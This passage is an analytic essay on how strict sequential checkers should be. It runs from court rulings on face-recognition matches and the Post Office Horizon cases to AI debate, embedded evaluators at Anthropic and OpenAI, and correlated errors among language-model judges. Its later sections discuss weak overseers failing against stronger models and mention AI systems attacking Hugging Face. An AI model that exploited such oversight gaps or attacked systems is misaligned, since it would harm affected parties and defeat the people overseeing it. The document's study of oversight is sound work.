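A trial judge who rules on a face match has fewer options. The judge can exclude the match or let the jury hear it, but can't accept it on the jury's behalf. Only the upper limit matters, because even a match that the judge thinks is almost certainly right goes to the jury. With the costs used so far, the judge should exclude a match that has more than a 29.6% chance of being wrong if the jury misses a fifth of wrong matches. If the jury misses four-fifths of them, the limit falls to 9.9%.

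The judge should therefore be stricter on questions that jurors handle badly. This quantifies the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' argument that a lower standard suits questions on which jurors are unlikely to be misled. If jurors would always notice that a still came from the wrong shop, m is zero, and the judge should exclude the still only if it is at least 89% likely to be the wrong one. This is close to the test of whether any reasonable jury could accept it.

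The formula gives less support to the preponderance standard, which excludes evidence only when it is more likely wrong than right. If a false pass is nine times as bad as a false block, that 50% threshold makes sense only for a jury that misses fewer than 8% of defects, and mock jurors have missed far more. If the two errors are equally bad (H and B both 10), the same threshold would suit a jury that misses 70%.

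One can defend the legal standard by arguing that the harms of the possible errors at this stage are closer to equal than they look. Letting the jury hear a wrong match is not as bad as convicting an innocent person, since the jury may have other evidence that clears the defendant. This argument is reasonable when there is other evidence, but weak when the case rests mostly on the match.

### When people change their behaviour in response

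So far, H and B have covered only what happens to the output under review, but checks also influence what people do before anything reaches a checker. If judges exclude matches from programs that nobody has tested on blurred pictures, developers have a reason to run the tests, though some might instead stop selling a good program because the tests cost too much.

These reactions are Kaplow's main subject. A lawsuit over past conduct usually comes too late to prevent the harm, so Kaplow values it chiefly for how the prospect of being sued affects behaviour, and weighs this against the lawsuit's cost. In the basic model, some people can commit a harmful act, such as fixing prices, and others can do something harmless that looks similar. They go ahead if the act is worth more to them than the legal costs and penalties they expect. Some of those who go ahead end up in court. A judge looks at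 preliminary evidence and either ends the case or lets it continue. Continuing costs money and produces more evidence. At the last stage, the court uses everything it has learned to decide on liability.

Suppose that letting a certain kind of case continue raises the expected cost of the harmful act from 50 to 60. People to whom the act is worth between 50 and 60 now give it up. Each time, society avoids the harm and the likely legal costs, and loses the benefit to the person, about 55 on average. The same decision also makes the harmless act riskier, so some people give that up too. Kaplow calls the first effect deterrence and the second chilling. An early judge should let a case continue only if

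deterrence gain > chilling cost + cost of continuing,

and the court at the last stage should impose liability only if

deterrence gain > chilling cost.

Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Multistage Adjudication*, proves that the early rule differs in kind from the final one, rather than being the same test with a lower bar. At the final stage, the court should impose liability whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a critical value that is the same for every case in the model. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a harmful act reaches the court with this evidence than a harmless one does. The critical value is the loss from deterring harmless acts divided by the net gain from deterring harmful ones, each for the same small rise in the expected cost of acting. If that rise would deter 60 harmless acts at a loss of 20 each, and 10 harmful acts at a net gain of 40 each, the critical value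 is 1,200 divided by 400, or 3.

No single level of strictness works at the early stage, because the cost of the next stage and the chance that it will settle anything vary from case to case. A judge may be right to end a fairly strong case that would take three years of document review but continue a weaker one that a single email could decide.

Even Kaplow's final rule differs from the last checker's formula above. If some evidence is ten times as common with harmful acts as with harmless ones, and 1 in 100 of the acts that courts see is harmful, an act with this evidence has a 9% chance of being harmful. If half of the acts are harmful, the chance is 91%. A checker who cares only about the case in hand should treat these two situations very differently. A court that wants to influence behaviour should look instead at how many people are on the verge of each kind of act, because a penalty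 can't deter acts already committed. The simple formula is probably enough for a hospital deciding whether to trust one scan. A rule on face matches also needs some of Kaplow's analysis, because police and developers will read the rule.

The US Supreme Court has struggled to describe an early threshold for lawsuits. In *Twombly* (2007) and *Iqbal* (2009), it held that a complaint must be "plausible" to survive a motion to dismiss, which is a request to throw out the case early. The Court denied that this was a probability requirement, yet asked for more than a "sheer possibility" that the defendant broke the law. Kaplow suggests reading "plausible" as a mixture of probability and consequences. A 10% chance of flu is enough to justify a vaccination, but you wouldn't cancel a trip to a close friend's wedding unless you were practically certain it was off. Kaplow doesn't claim that the justices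 had this in mind, but the reading makes sense of two statements that otherwise seem odd together.

Kaplow finds that expensive litigation can be a reason to let cases continue as well as a reason to end them early. Letting cases continue deters people from acts that might lead to litigation, and the more expensive litigation is, the more each deterred act saves. The defendant's own legal bills also deter people, although they fall on the innocent and the guilty alike.

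Lawyers often say that a judge should let a case continue if only the defendant has the crucial information. Kaplow's analysis supports this when such secrecy is typical, because courts would otherwise end most such cases early and deter very little. If secrecy is unusual, the other cases already provide deterrence, so continuing a case where the defendant holds the information adds less. Secrecy may well be typical in lawsuits against AI developers, since they normally hold the code and the test results.

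### Should later stages be stricter?

Kaplow finds little basis for a general rule that each stage of a legal case should be stricter than the last, though many lawyers assume it should be. Under that assumption, a plaintiff in a US civil case should find it fairly easy to survive a motion to dismiss, harder to survive summary judgment (a ruling after the parties have exchanged evidence but before trial), and hardest to win at trial.

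One reason is that ending a case early avoids the cost of every later stage. After the trial, almost no cost is left to avoid, which is a reason to be less strict at the end. The upper limit from the referral formula shows the same effect. If the cost of the next stage rises from 1 to 7, an early checker who can only block or send on should block at 7.4%, although a last checker would still pass anything below 10%. It can therefore make sense to require stronger evidence for starting a trial than for winning one, though Kaplow admits that this may seem jarring.

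Other considerations favour raising the bar at later stages. By then a court already knows a lot, so it has less to gain from waiting to learn more, and some cases that looked promising at first will have turned out badly. Cost savings favour lowering the bar instead, so whether it should rise or fall depends on the particular system.

The strictness of one stage also affects how strict the others should be. If the first stage ends most cases, the remaining cases tend to be stronger and overall deterrence is weaker, so later stages can usually let cases proceed more readily. If the first stage lets nearly everything through, later stages should usually be stricter. If a later decision-maker is too quick to impose liability, the early judge should compensate by ending more cases. This assumes that the reason for a stage's strictness is specific to that stage. If judges end cases early because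 the conduct does little harm, the same reason applies at later stages.

An overly strict late stage does not necessarily call for a more lenient early one. If the later stage will reject most cases anyway, sending them there may only waste money. Suppose the next checker misses just 5% of defects but blocks 80% of sound outputs. With the original costs, the early checker's upper limit falls from 29.6% to 15.4%.

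### Can anyone know the numbers?

The most obvious objection is that nobody knows q, H or m, let alone how many people a ruling will deter. Kaplow largely accepts this about courts, and calls their informational challenges "daunting". Judges see little of what it costs the parties to collect evidence. They never see the people who decided against an act because of an earlier ruling, and settlements hide much of the rest. Experience doesn't necessarily help, because if all the judges lacked the relevant facts, pooling their decisions can't supply them.

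Kaplow mostly replies with ways to get better information to whoever decides. Specialist courts can build up knowledge of one field, and an expert agency can publish what it knows about how common abuses are. Legislators can set a higher or lower threshold for a whole class of cases. The parties can attach expert reports to their first filings, although each side can usually find an expert who agrees with it. Even without these, a judge can ask how harmful the alleged conduct is, how easily innocent conduct could look the same, and what the next stage will cost.

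Rough numbers may also be good enough for a checker who can refer. Suppose H is known only to lie between 45 and 180. A last checker's threshold could then be anything from 5% to 18%, so the checker can't tell which decision is right for an output with a 12% chance of a defect. For an early checker with the better of the two colleagues in the example, referring an output with a 5.4% to 17.8% chance of a defect is the right choice wherever H falls between 45 and 180. Having a decent second checker makes it much less important to know exactly how bad a mistake would be. It becomes more important to know how often that second checker misses defects, but an organisation can measure this by planting known errors in the work.

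A second objection is that judges may not apply the rule they are given. If a US federal judge refuses to dismiss a case, the defendant usually can't appeal right away, and the case will probably settle before an appeal court sees it. A stricter standard therefore makes a difference only if judges want to use it. Judges also have their own reasons to dismiss cases, since dismissals reduce their workload and some kinds of lawsuit bore them.

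Kaplow sees some good in this freedom. A judge can put off ruling on a motion to dismiss and meanwhile allow the plaintiff a few documents or one interview under oath, which splits one expensive stage into a cheap one and, if necessary, an expensive one. Kaplow quotes the law professor Robert Bone, who doubts that judges can predict the benefits of such evidence well enough to do this in complex cases. An organisation checking its own AI outputs is in a better position, because it can write the threshold down and check whether people follow it.

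Some people will reject the approach for a different reason, which is that it treats punishing the innocent as a harm that large enough benefits can outweigh. Setting H very high partly answers this objection, but it can't express the view that a defendant has a right to a careful hearing whatever the hearing costs. Kaplow's stated aim is social welfare, meaning the well-being of everyone in society. Readers who think that rights limit the pursuit of welfare will accept the algebra more readily for hospital scans than for criminal trials.

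### Every checker or any checker?

Strictness also depends on how an organisation combines its checkers' decisions. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986), Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of choosing projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every checker approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, as when an inventor rejected by one company takes the idea to another. Whatever the checkers' abilities, a hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects and fewer good ones than a polyarchy.

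Suppose one checker misses 10% of defective outputs and blocks 5% of sound ones, a second misses 20% and blocks 10%, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Defective outputs passed | Sound outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First checker alone | 10% | 5% |
| Second checker alone | 20% | 10% |
| Both must approve | 2% | 14.5% |
| Either can approve | 28% | 0.5% |

If both checkers must approve an output, a defective one gets through only when both miss it. The first misses 10% of defective outputs and the second misses 20%, so 2% get through if their misses are independent. The checkers approve 95% and 90% of sound outputs, so both approve 85.5% and the other 14.5% are rejected. People who add a check tend to mention the 2% and forget the 14.5%. If the second checker misses everything the first one misses, 10% of defective outputs still get through.

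The two rules give different results only when the checkers disagree, so choosing between them means deciding what to do with disputed outputs. Sah and Stiglitz say that an organisation should accept projects with mixed reviews if such projects are profitable on average. Here the checkers disagree about 26% of defective outputs and 14% of sound ones. With H = 90 and B = 10, blocking the disputed outputs is better if more than about 5.6% of all outputs are defective.

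Sometimes it is better not to use a second checker. If 5% of outputs are defective, relying on the first checker alone gives an average loss of 0.93 per output. Even if the second check is free, the loss rises to 1.31 if either checker can approve an output and to 1.47 if both must. An output that passes the first check has about a 0.6% chance of being defective, and a second check with the second checker's error rates is worthwhile only if that chance is above 2.7%. If 30% of outputs were defective, the chance after the first check would be about 4%, and the second check would be worthwhile.

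These figures assume that checkers apply the same standard under every rule, but they should adjust it to the rule. Sah and Stiglitz show that each checker should be more lenient in a hierarchy, where every checker must approve a project, than in a polyarchy, where one approval is enough. Someone else in a hierarchy will recheck whatever a checker approves, whereas approval in a polyarchy is final, and other checkers have already rejected some of the projects that arrive.

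This adjustment can change which system is better. With fixed error rates, the polyarchy does worse relative to the other system as the share of bad projects rises. But in an example where the checkers choose their own standards, the polyarchy does better exactly when bad projects outnumber good ones. A company that adds a second compulsory approval without telling the first reviewer to relax their standards will therefore probably block too much. However, a first reviewer who does relax them is relying on the second to review properly.

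*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) considers the rules between requiring every checker's approval and requiring only one. Suppose three independent checkers each pass 20% of defective outputs and block 10% of sound ones. If all three must approve, the group passes 0.8% of defective outputs but blocks 27.1% of sound ones. If two approvals are enough, it passes 10.4% and blocks 2.8%, so it makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than any member alone. Sah and Stiglitz find that a simple majority is best when members are equally prone to both mistakes and an unchecked project would break even on average. The group should require more approvals if unchecked projects would lose money and members accept bad projects more readily than they reject good ones.

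A majority vote requires more reviews than a sequence, because every committee member reviews every output, whereas a sequence stops at the first rejection. If all three checkers above must approve, a sequence needs on average about 1.2 reviews for a defective output and 2.7 for a sound one, while a committee always needs three.

A trial is mostly a hierarchy, because both the judge and the jury have to accept a face match. That should keep false passes low but cause more false blocks, which makes sense where a wrongful conviction is the worse mistake.

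### Legal standards do not form one scale

Sufficiency, preponderance and reasonable doubt usually apply to different questions, such as where a still came from, whether a program works on blurred pictures and whether the defendant is guilty. So when a court moves from one standard to the next, it usually isn't becoming stricter about the same question.

Counting the cases each stage stops also doesn't show which stage is stricter. Kaplow points out that a first stage may end most cases only because most are hopeless, even if its standard is very low. A later stage that ends a fifth of the remaining cases, including some quite good ones, may be much stricter.

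A judge who is 95% sure that an AI program is reliable has not found that a particular output is 95% likely to be right. The British police program made few mistakes at the 0.80 setting in the National Physical Laboratory's test, and a judge could easily decide that it is reliable. But suppose nine out of ten people the police search for are not in the database. At the error rates from that test, about 99 of every 1,000 searches would return the right person and about 24 would return a stranger, so roughly one match in five would be wrong. In the formulas, q is the chance that the match in this case is wrong.

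## Can checkers with a stake in the result be relied on to find errors?

A trial relies on people who want to win. A defence lawyer who would expose a false facial recognition match would attack a correct one just as hard, and the prosecutor has the opposite bias. Economists have worked out when a decision-maker can learn the truth from biased people, and when two biased investigators are better value than one neutral one. Both results depend on conditions that often don't hold when the disputed evidence comes from a computer.

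### Why rivals can bring out the truth

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985; journal publication 1986) examines what happens when interested parties can hide facts but can't forge them. Suppose both sides in the face match case have the same full set of tests on blurred stills, in which the program puts forward a stranger in 20% of searches. The judge is naive and believes whatever the evidence so far suggests. If the prosecutor shows only the best tests and the judge concludes that the rate is 5%, the defence gains by producing the rest. If the defence shows only the worst tests and the judge concludes that it is 40%, the prosecutor gains by producing the rest. The judge's estimate can only stay at 20%, because at any other figure one side has both a reason to correct it and the proof.

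A shrewd judge may not need two parties. Suppose only the developer has test results, and the judge knows that it has them. The judge can assume that silence means the worst possible result, so a developer with a better result will disclose it. But this fails if the judge doesn't know that the tests exist, or isn't willing to hold silence against the developer.

A naive judge depends on the parties wanting opposite things. A police force and the company that sold it the software may both want the program to look accurate, and a third checker with the same interest wouldn't correct either of them. Complete opposition can be very effective. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) studies rivals who can each run their own tests, when one's gain is the other's loss. It shows that if there are only two possibilities, such as a right match or a wrong one, the truth always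 comes out in equilibrium (when neither side can gain by changing its plan), as long as somebody cares what the decision-maker learns.

### Why two advocates can cost less than one investigator

Milgrom and Roberts assume that the parties already have the facts, but usually somebody has to find them. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked whom a decision-maker should hire to do that. Suppose a city council could expand police use of face recognition, cut it, or leave it unchanged. There may be evidence for expanding and evidence for cutting. If the council has only one kind, it should act on it, and if it has both kinds or neither, it should keep the current policy. A search for either kind costs £12,000 and succeeds 40% of the time. The council can't tell how hard anyone has looked, so it pays a bonus that depends on what it decides.

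Suppose the council hires one neutral investigator, who gets the bonus if the council changes anything. Searching for one kind of evidence gives a 40% chance of a change. Searching for both gives a 48% chance (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because the findings cancel out if both searches succeed, and the council changes nothing. The second search adds only 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least £150,000 to justify another £12,000 of work. With a £150,000 bonus, the council pays £72,000 on average.

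Now suppose it hires an advocate for each side and pays each one only when the decision goes their way. An advocate wins when their own search succeeds and the other fails, which happens 24% of the time. A bonus of £50,000 is enough to make each advocate search, and the average bill for both is £24,000, exactly what the searches cost. If searches succeeded half the time or more, no bonus would persuade the neutral investigator to do both searches.

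*Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the model, finds that partisans are still cheaper to hire than impartial agents when the council can pay for evidence instead of decisions. A more practical worry is that advocates have an incentive to hide evidence that helps the other side. But the neutral investigator in the example also has an incentive to hide evidence, because reporting two successes means losing the bonus.

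Some lawyers have a more direct stake in the result than others. US ethics rules forbid criminal defence lawyers from charging fees that depend on the verdict, so their motive to find errors has to come from reputation, conscience or the client. Even lawyers with a motive don't always check, and opposing lawyers have missed invented citations that they could have exposed with a few minutes' work.

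### Money, hidden data and facts nobody can prove

Suppose one of the council's advocates can't afford to search. When the other finds evidence, the council acts on it, although 40% of the time the missing search would have turned up a reason not to. The council therefore makes this avoidable mistake in 16% of all cases. It can't tell which ones, because whenever it acts, it has seen only one side's evidence. A court is in the same position when a defendant can't afford a software expert.

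Money doesn't help a checker if only the other side has the data. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that competing persuaders reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, whatever each of them wants, if roughly any evidence they could produce together could also be produced by each of them alone. A defendant who can't run the program doesn't meet this condition, so a more hostile opponent, or an additional one, won't necessarily reveal more of the truth.

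Some facts cannot be proved. Alain Vizcay Osorio could prove that he was not at the bank, but a man who was at home alone would have no evidence to give the court, even though he would know just as surely that the match was wrong. Parties may also fake evidence. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* proposes a model in which the cost of producing evidence depends on what a person did. An employee who was at work can produce a timesheet and two colleagues as witnesses for almost nothing, while one who wasn't has to forge the timesheet and bribe the colleagues. In this model, evidence that someone could fake can still be useful if faking it costs enough.

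### The Post Office prosecutions

Britain's Post Office cases met almost none of these conditions. Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu built and ran, was conventional software, not AI. From about 2000 it kept the accounts of local branches, whose managers, called subpostmasters, had to make good any shortfall. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often accused the subpostmaster of theft or false accounting. It was at once the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015 in cases connected with Horizon, and the Post Office itself brought about 700 of these.

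A subpostmaster knew she had not taken the money but usually had no way to prove it. She could see her own branch's figures, while Fujitsu had the underlying records and a log of known errors. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers hired a computer expert and asked repeatedly for Horizon data. Days before the trial, the Post Office's criminal lawyers received a report of a bug that had upset the accounts of dozens of branches, but nobody gave it to the defence. The jury convicted her, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison while she was pregnant. Many other subpostmasters pleaded guilty, some of them to avoid a more serious charge, so no jury examined the evidence against them.

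The errors came to light in court once the two sides were more evenly matched. Alan Bates and more than 500 other subpostmasters sued the Post Office with money from a litigation funder, and obtained the error log it had resisted handing over. The Post Office settled in December 2019 for £57.75 million, of which about £46 million went on legal and funding costs. Days later the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with the system. Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

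English law had made the imbalance worse by presuming that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required the party relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing that requirement because it thought the requirement was burdensome and most computer errors were either obvious or caused by mistakes in data entry. After the repeal, the accused had to point to some evidence of a fault before the prosecutor had to prove that the computer had been working. Courts therefore had to assume that the computer had worked when test results were missing, even if the accuser could have obtained them, whereas the shrewd judge in Milgrom and Roberts would take their absence as a sign of a fault.

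The presumption wasn't the only cause. Defendants could have rebutted it if the Post Office had given them the error log, and the Court of Appeal blamed the failure to disclose. But disclosure depends on the prosecutor's cooperation, whereas a duty to prove reliability weakens the case of a prosecutor who has no evidence of it.

In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists led by Paul Marshall proposed a middle course, in which the party relying on a system would first disclose its known bugs, error logs and audits, and would have to prove the system reliable only if these raised doubts. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice began a review with a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. The ministry suggested separating what software generates, such as Horizon's balances, from what it only stores or carries, such as photographs and text messages. This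 distinction is sensible, since requiring proof for every text message would bring back the burden that the Law Commission complained about. A face match would count as generated. The presumption was still in force when the call closed that April.

### Two AI models arguing before a weaker judge

In AI debate, two models that see the same material argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that lying is harder than exposing a lie. In their toy experiment, a weak image classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59% of the time with random pixels and 89% when two opposing players chose which pixels to reveal.

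Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models, using a reading test. The debaters could see a story that the judge could not, and a program marked which of their quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the correct answer of two 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% for judges who had neither the story nor a debate. The checked quotations are the kind of proof that Milgrom and Roberts assume. Later the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate worked better than a single AI adviser, but when the judge could already see everything, it was not consistently better than having the judge answer alone.

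People's existing beliefs affect how much they benefit from hearing AI advisers debate. In a 2025 experiment by Salman Rahman and colleagues, participants judged claims about Covid-19 after hearing either two AI advisers argue opposite sides or one adviser argue one side. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% overall, but by about 15% for people with mainstream views and less than 5% for sceptics. AI models that played the part of people with particular backgrounds judged 78.5% of claims correctly, compared with 70.1% for the real people.

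Other results from 2025 are less encouraging. Joshua Engels and colleagues treated oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger model, and rated the players on the scale used for chess. At a gap of 400 points, the stronger of two chess players should score about ten times as much as the weaker. For a gap of that size, the researchers estimated that the overseer would succeed 51.7% of the time in the debate game, even with intermediate models helping. Their estimates for three other games, which included spotting a hidden flaw in computer code, were between 9% and 14%. The estimates for all four games fall further for stronger models.

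A judge also can't learn much from how confident the debaters are. Pradyumna Prasad and Minh Nhat Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates among ten language models and privately asked each side to estimate its chance of winning. The two estimates should add up to 100%, so the average should be 50%. It was 73% at the start and 83% by the final round. A model this overconfident may never signal that its case is weak.

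Debate also has a problem in principle, which is that a dishonest debater can build a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find. Both debaters may suspect that the conclusion is wrong, but the honest one can't show the judge where the argument fails. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) designed a form of debate to prevent this. One model breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so it doesn't have to locate the flaw. They prove that honesty can win under certain assumptions, one of which is that the argument doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. Whether real arguments meet this condition is an empirical question.

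Most of these experiments also give one debater the right answer. In practice, both models may be wrong, and the judge would then choose whichever wrong answer was argued more persuasively.

### When the checked party pays the checker

Unlike debaters, many checkers work without an opponent and are paid by the organisation they check. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 of these plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

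Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot). Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%, so the auditors missed at least 88% of the violations. In the earlier example, a referral is worth at most about 1.1 if the checker misses that share of errors, compared with 6.3 if the checker misses a fifth of them.

The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by polluting less. Firms that audited plants in both groups at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new system, which suggests that the arrangement mattered more than the auditors' character. But the trial changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them and how likely they were to be caught all at once, so it can't show how much a central fund alone would help.

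### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators used to test AI models mostly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Its main example is an attack by OpenAI's AI systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The attack arose from problems much earlier in development. Apollo had a stake in the argument because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, working inside a company, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

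In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give evaluators access like an employee's. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners working inside the banks they supervise. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the organisations METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail and says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

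| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | A few models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents, for six weeks |
| Payment | None for its autumn 2026 assessment, but free use of AI models | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redaction | Anthropic decides what falls within agreed categories of sensitive information | OpenAI can ask for the removal of non-public information |
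| Right to publish | Yes, and Anthropic can't veto findings | Yes, except results about models that only OpenAI uses |

The last restriction on Transluce is serious because Apollo argued that some of the worst problems arise in models that nobody outside the company has seen. Transluce can report which requests for more access OpenAI refused. Transluce's full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than the company's managers will read them, though those people are still inside the organisation.

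Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a condition that Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say that it declined. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but thinks they fall well short of what OpenAI promised. He says Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers.

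Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, makes a similar complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). No evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages, and only two of the four seem free to talk to staff. She thinks casual conversations matter because employees point out what evaluators have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

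METR's first big report from Anthropic shows both what access can achieve and how redaction limits it. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It had also compared the company's private and public risk reports. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Outsiders could not have known from the public version that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

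But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Reviews can be published with less redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. The October report covered the speed of a company's research, which is much closer to what competitors want to know.

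A committee of British MPs then asked Anthropic for the full version. The company refused on 4 December in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), saying that the missing material could help other developers and accepting that its absence makes METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair replied that day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). Byrne seems right, because a fear of helping competitors is a reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a second checker who would keep it confidential.

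Money is less of a problem at METR, which is funded by donations, than it was in Gujarat. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. But METR does depend on companies letting it return. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes METR's warning that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic also dropped a planned check midway through METR's assessment, on how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable, whereas a plant under Gujarat's new system couldn't choose its auditor or shorten the audit.

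Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and has staff with close social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges adds that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards that accountants must meet. METR discloses such ties. In the Anthropic report, it said that one team member had declined a job offer from the company and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust METR, but they would need the redacted evidence to test whether that trust is justified.

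Even full access wouldn't make this an audit like those in Gujarat, where the law set a limit and a second technician could take another sample from the same chimney. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies don't make standard claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and that researchers have no settled way to measure it. It is therefore too early to talk of auditing, and open evidence matters more because researchers need it to develop the standards. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Public funding would copy one part of the Gujarat reform. To copy the repeat measurements too, a second evaluator whom the company did not choose would have to be allowed to see what the first one saw.

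## What goes wrong when one checker counts on another?

A second checker often removes fewer errors than its own record suggests. The same outputs may fool both checkers, as when two face recognition programs pick the same lookalike. The later checker may defer to the earlier verdict, or either may put in less effort because someone else will look too. These problems need different remedies. Hiding the first verdict prevents deference but not the other two problems, because checkers can share errors without knowing about each other, and effort can drop as soon as a checker knows that another exists.

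### How much shared errors cost

Two checkers have correlated errors if they make them on the same outputs more often than chance would produce. Suppose one checker misses a share m₁ of defective outputs and another misses m₂. The share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are independent, ρ is zero and only the first term is left. The square root is the product of the two standard deviations, and multiplying it by the correlation gives the extra overlap.

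If the two checkers miss 10% and 20% of defects, the first term is 2% and the square root is 12%. A correlation of 0.5 then adds 6 percentage points, so both checkers miss 8% of defects instead of 2%. The second checker misses 20% of all defects but 80% of those the first one missed. In the earlier example, a checker who missed 80% of defects was not worth a referral. At a correlation of about 0.67, the highest possible with these miss rates, the second checker catches nothing that the first one missed.

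The one small benefit of correlated errors is that two checkers wrongly block fewer sound outputs in total when they block the same ones. If they wrongly block 5% and 10% of sound outputs and both must approve, a correlation of 0.5 cuts the total from 14.5% to 11.2%. This reduction does not make up for four times as many false passes.

### Language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models answered the multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a larger leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But models from the same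 company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even after controlling for shared companies and similar designs.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, with more capable models making more similar mistakes. The team also had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the team accounted for those models' accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test. This is probably because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake.

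Taking a vote among several models is a common response, but it helps less than it would if the models erred independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas the expected number for independent judges with the same error rates is less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

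Because of this loss, n judges with an average correlation of ρ provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) calculates this number for ten judges built from five small open models, and for a panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. *SynthAVE* (2026) calculates it for 21 judges that check product labels for online shops.

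| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
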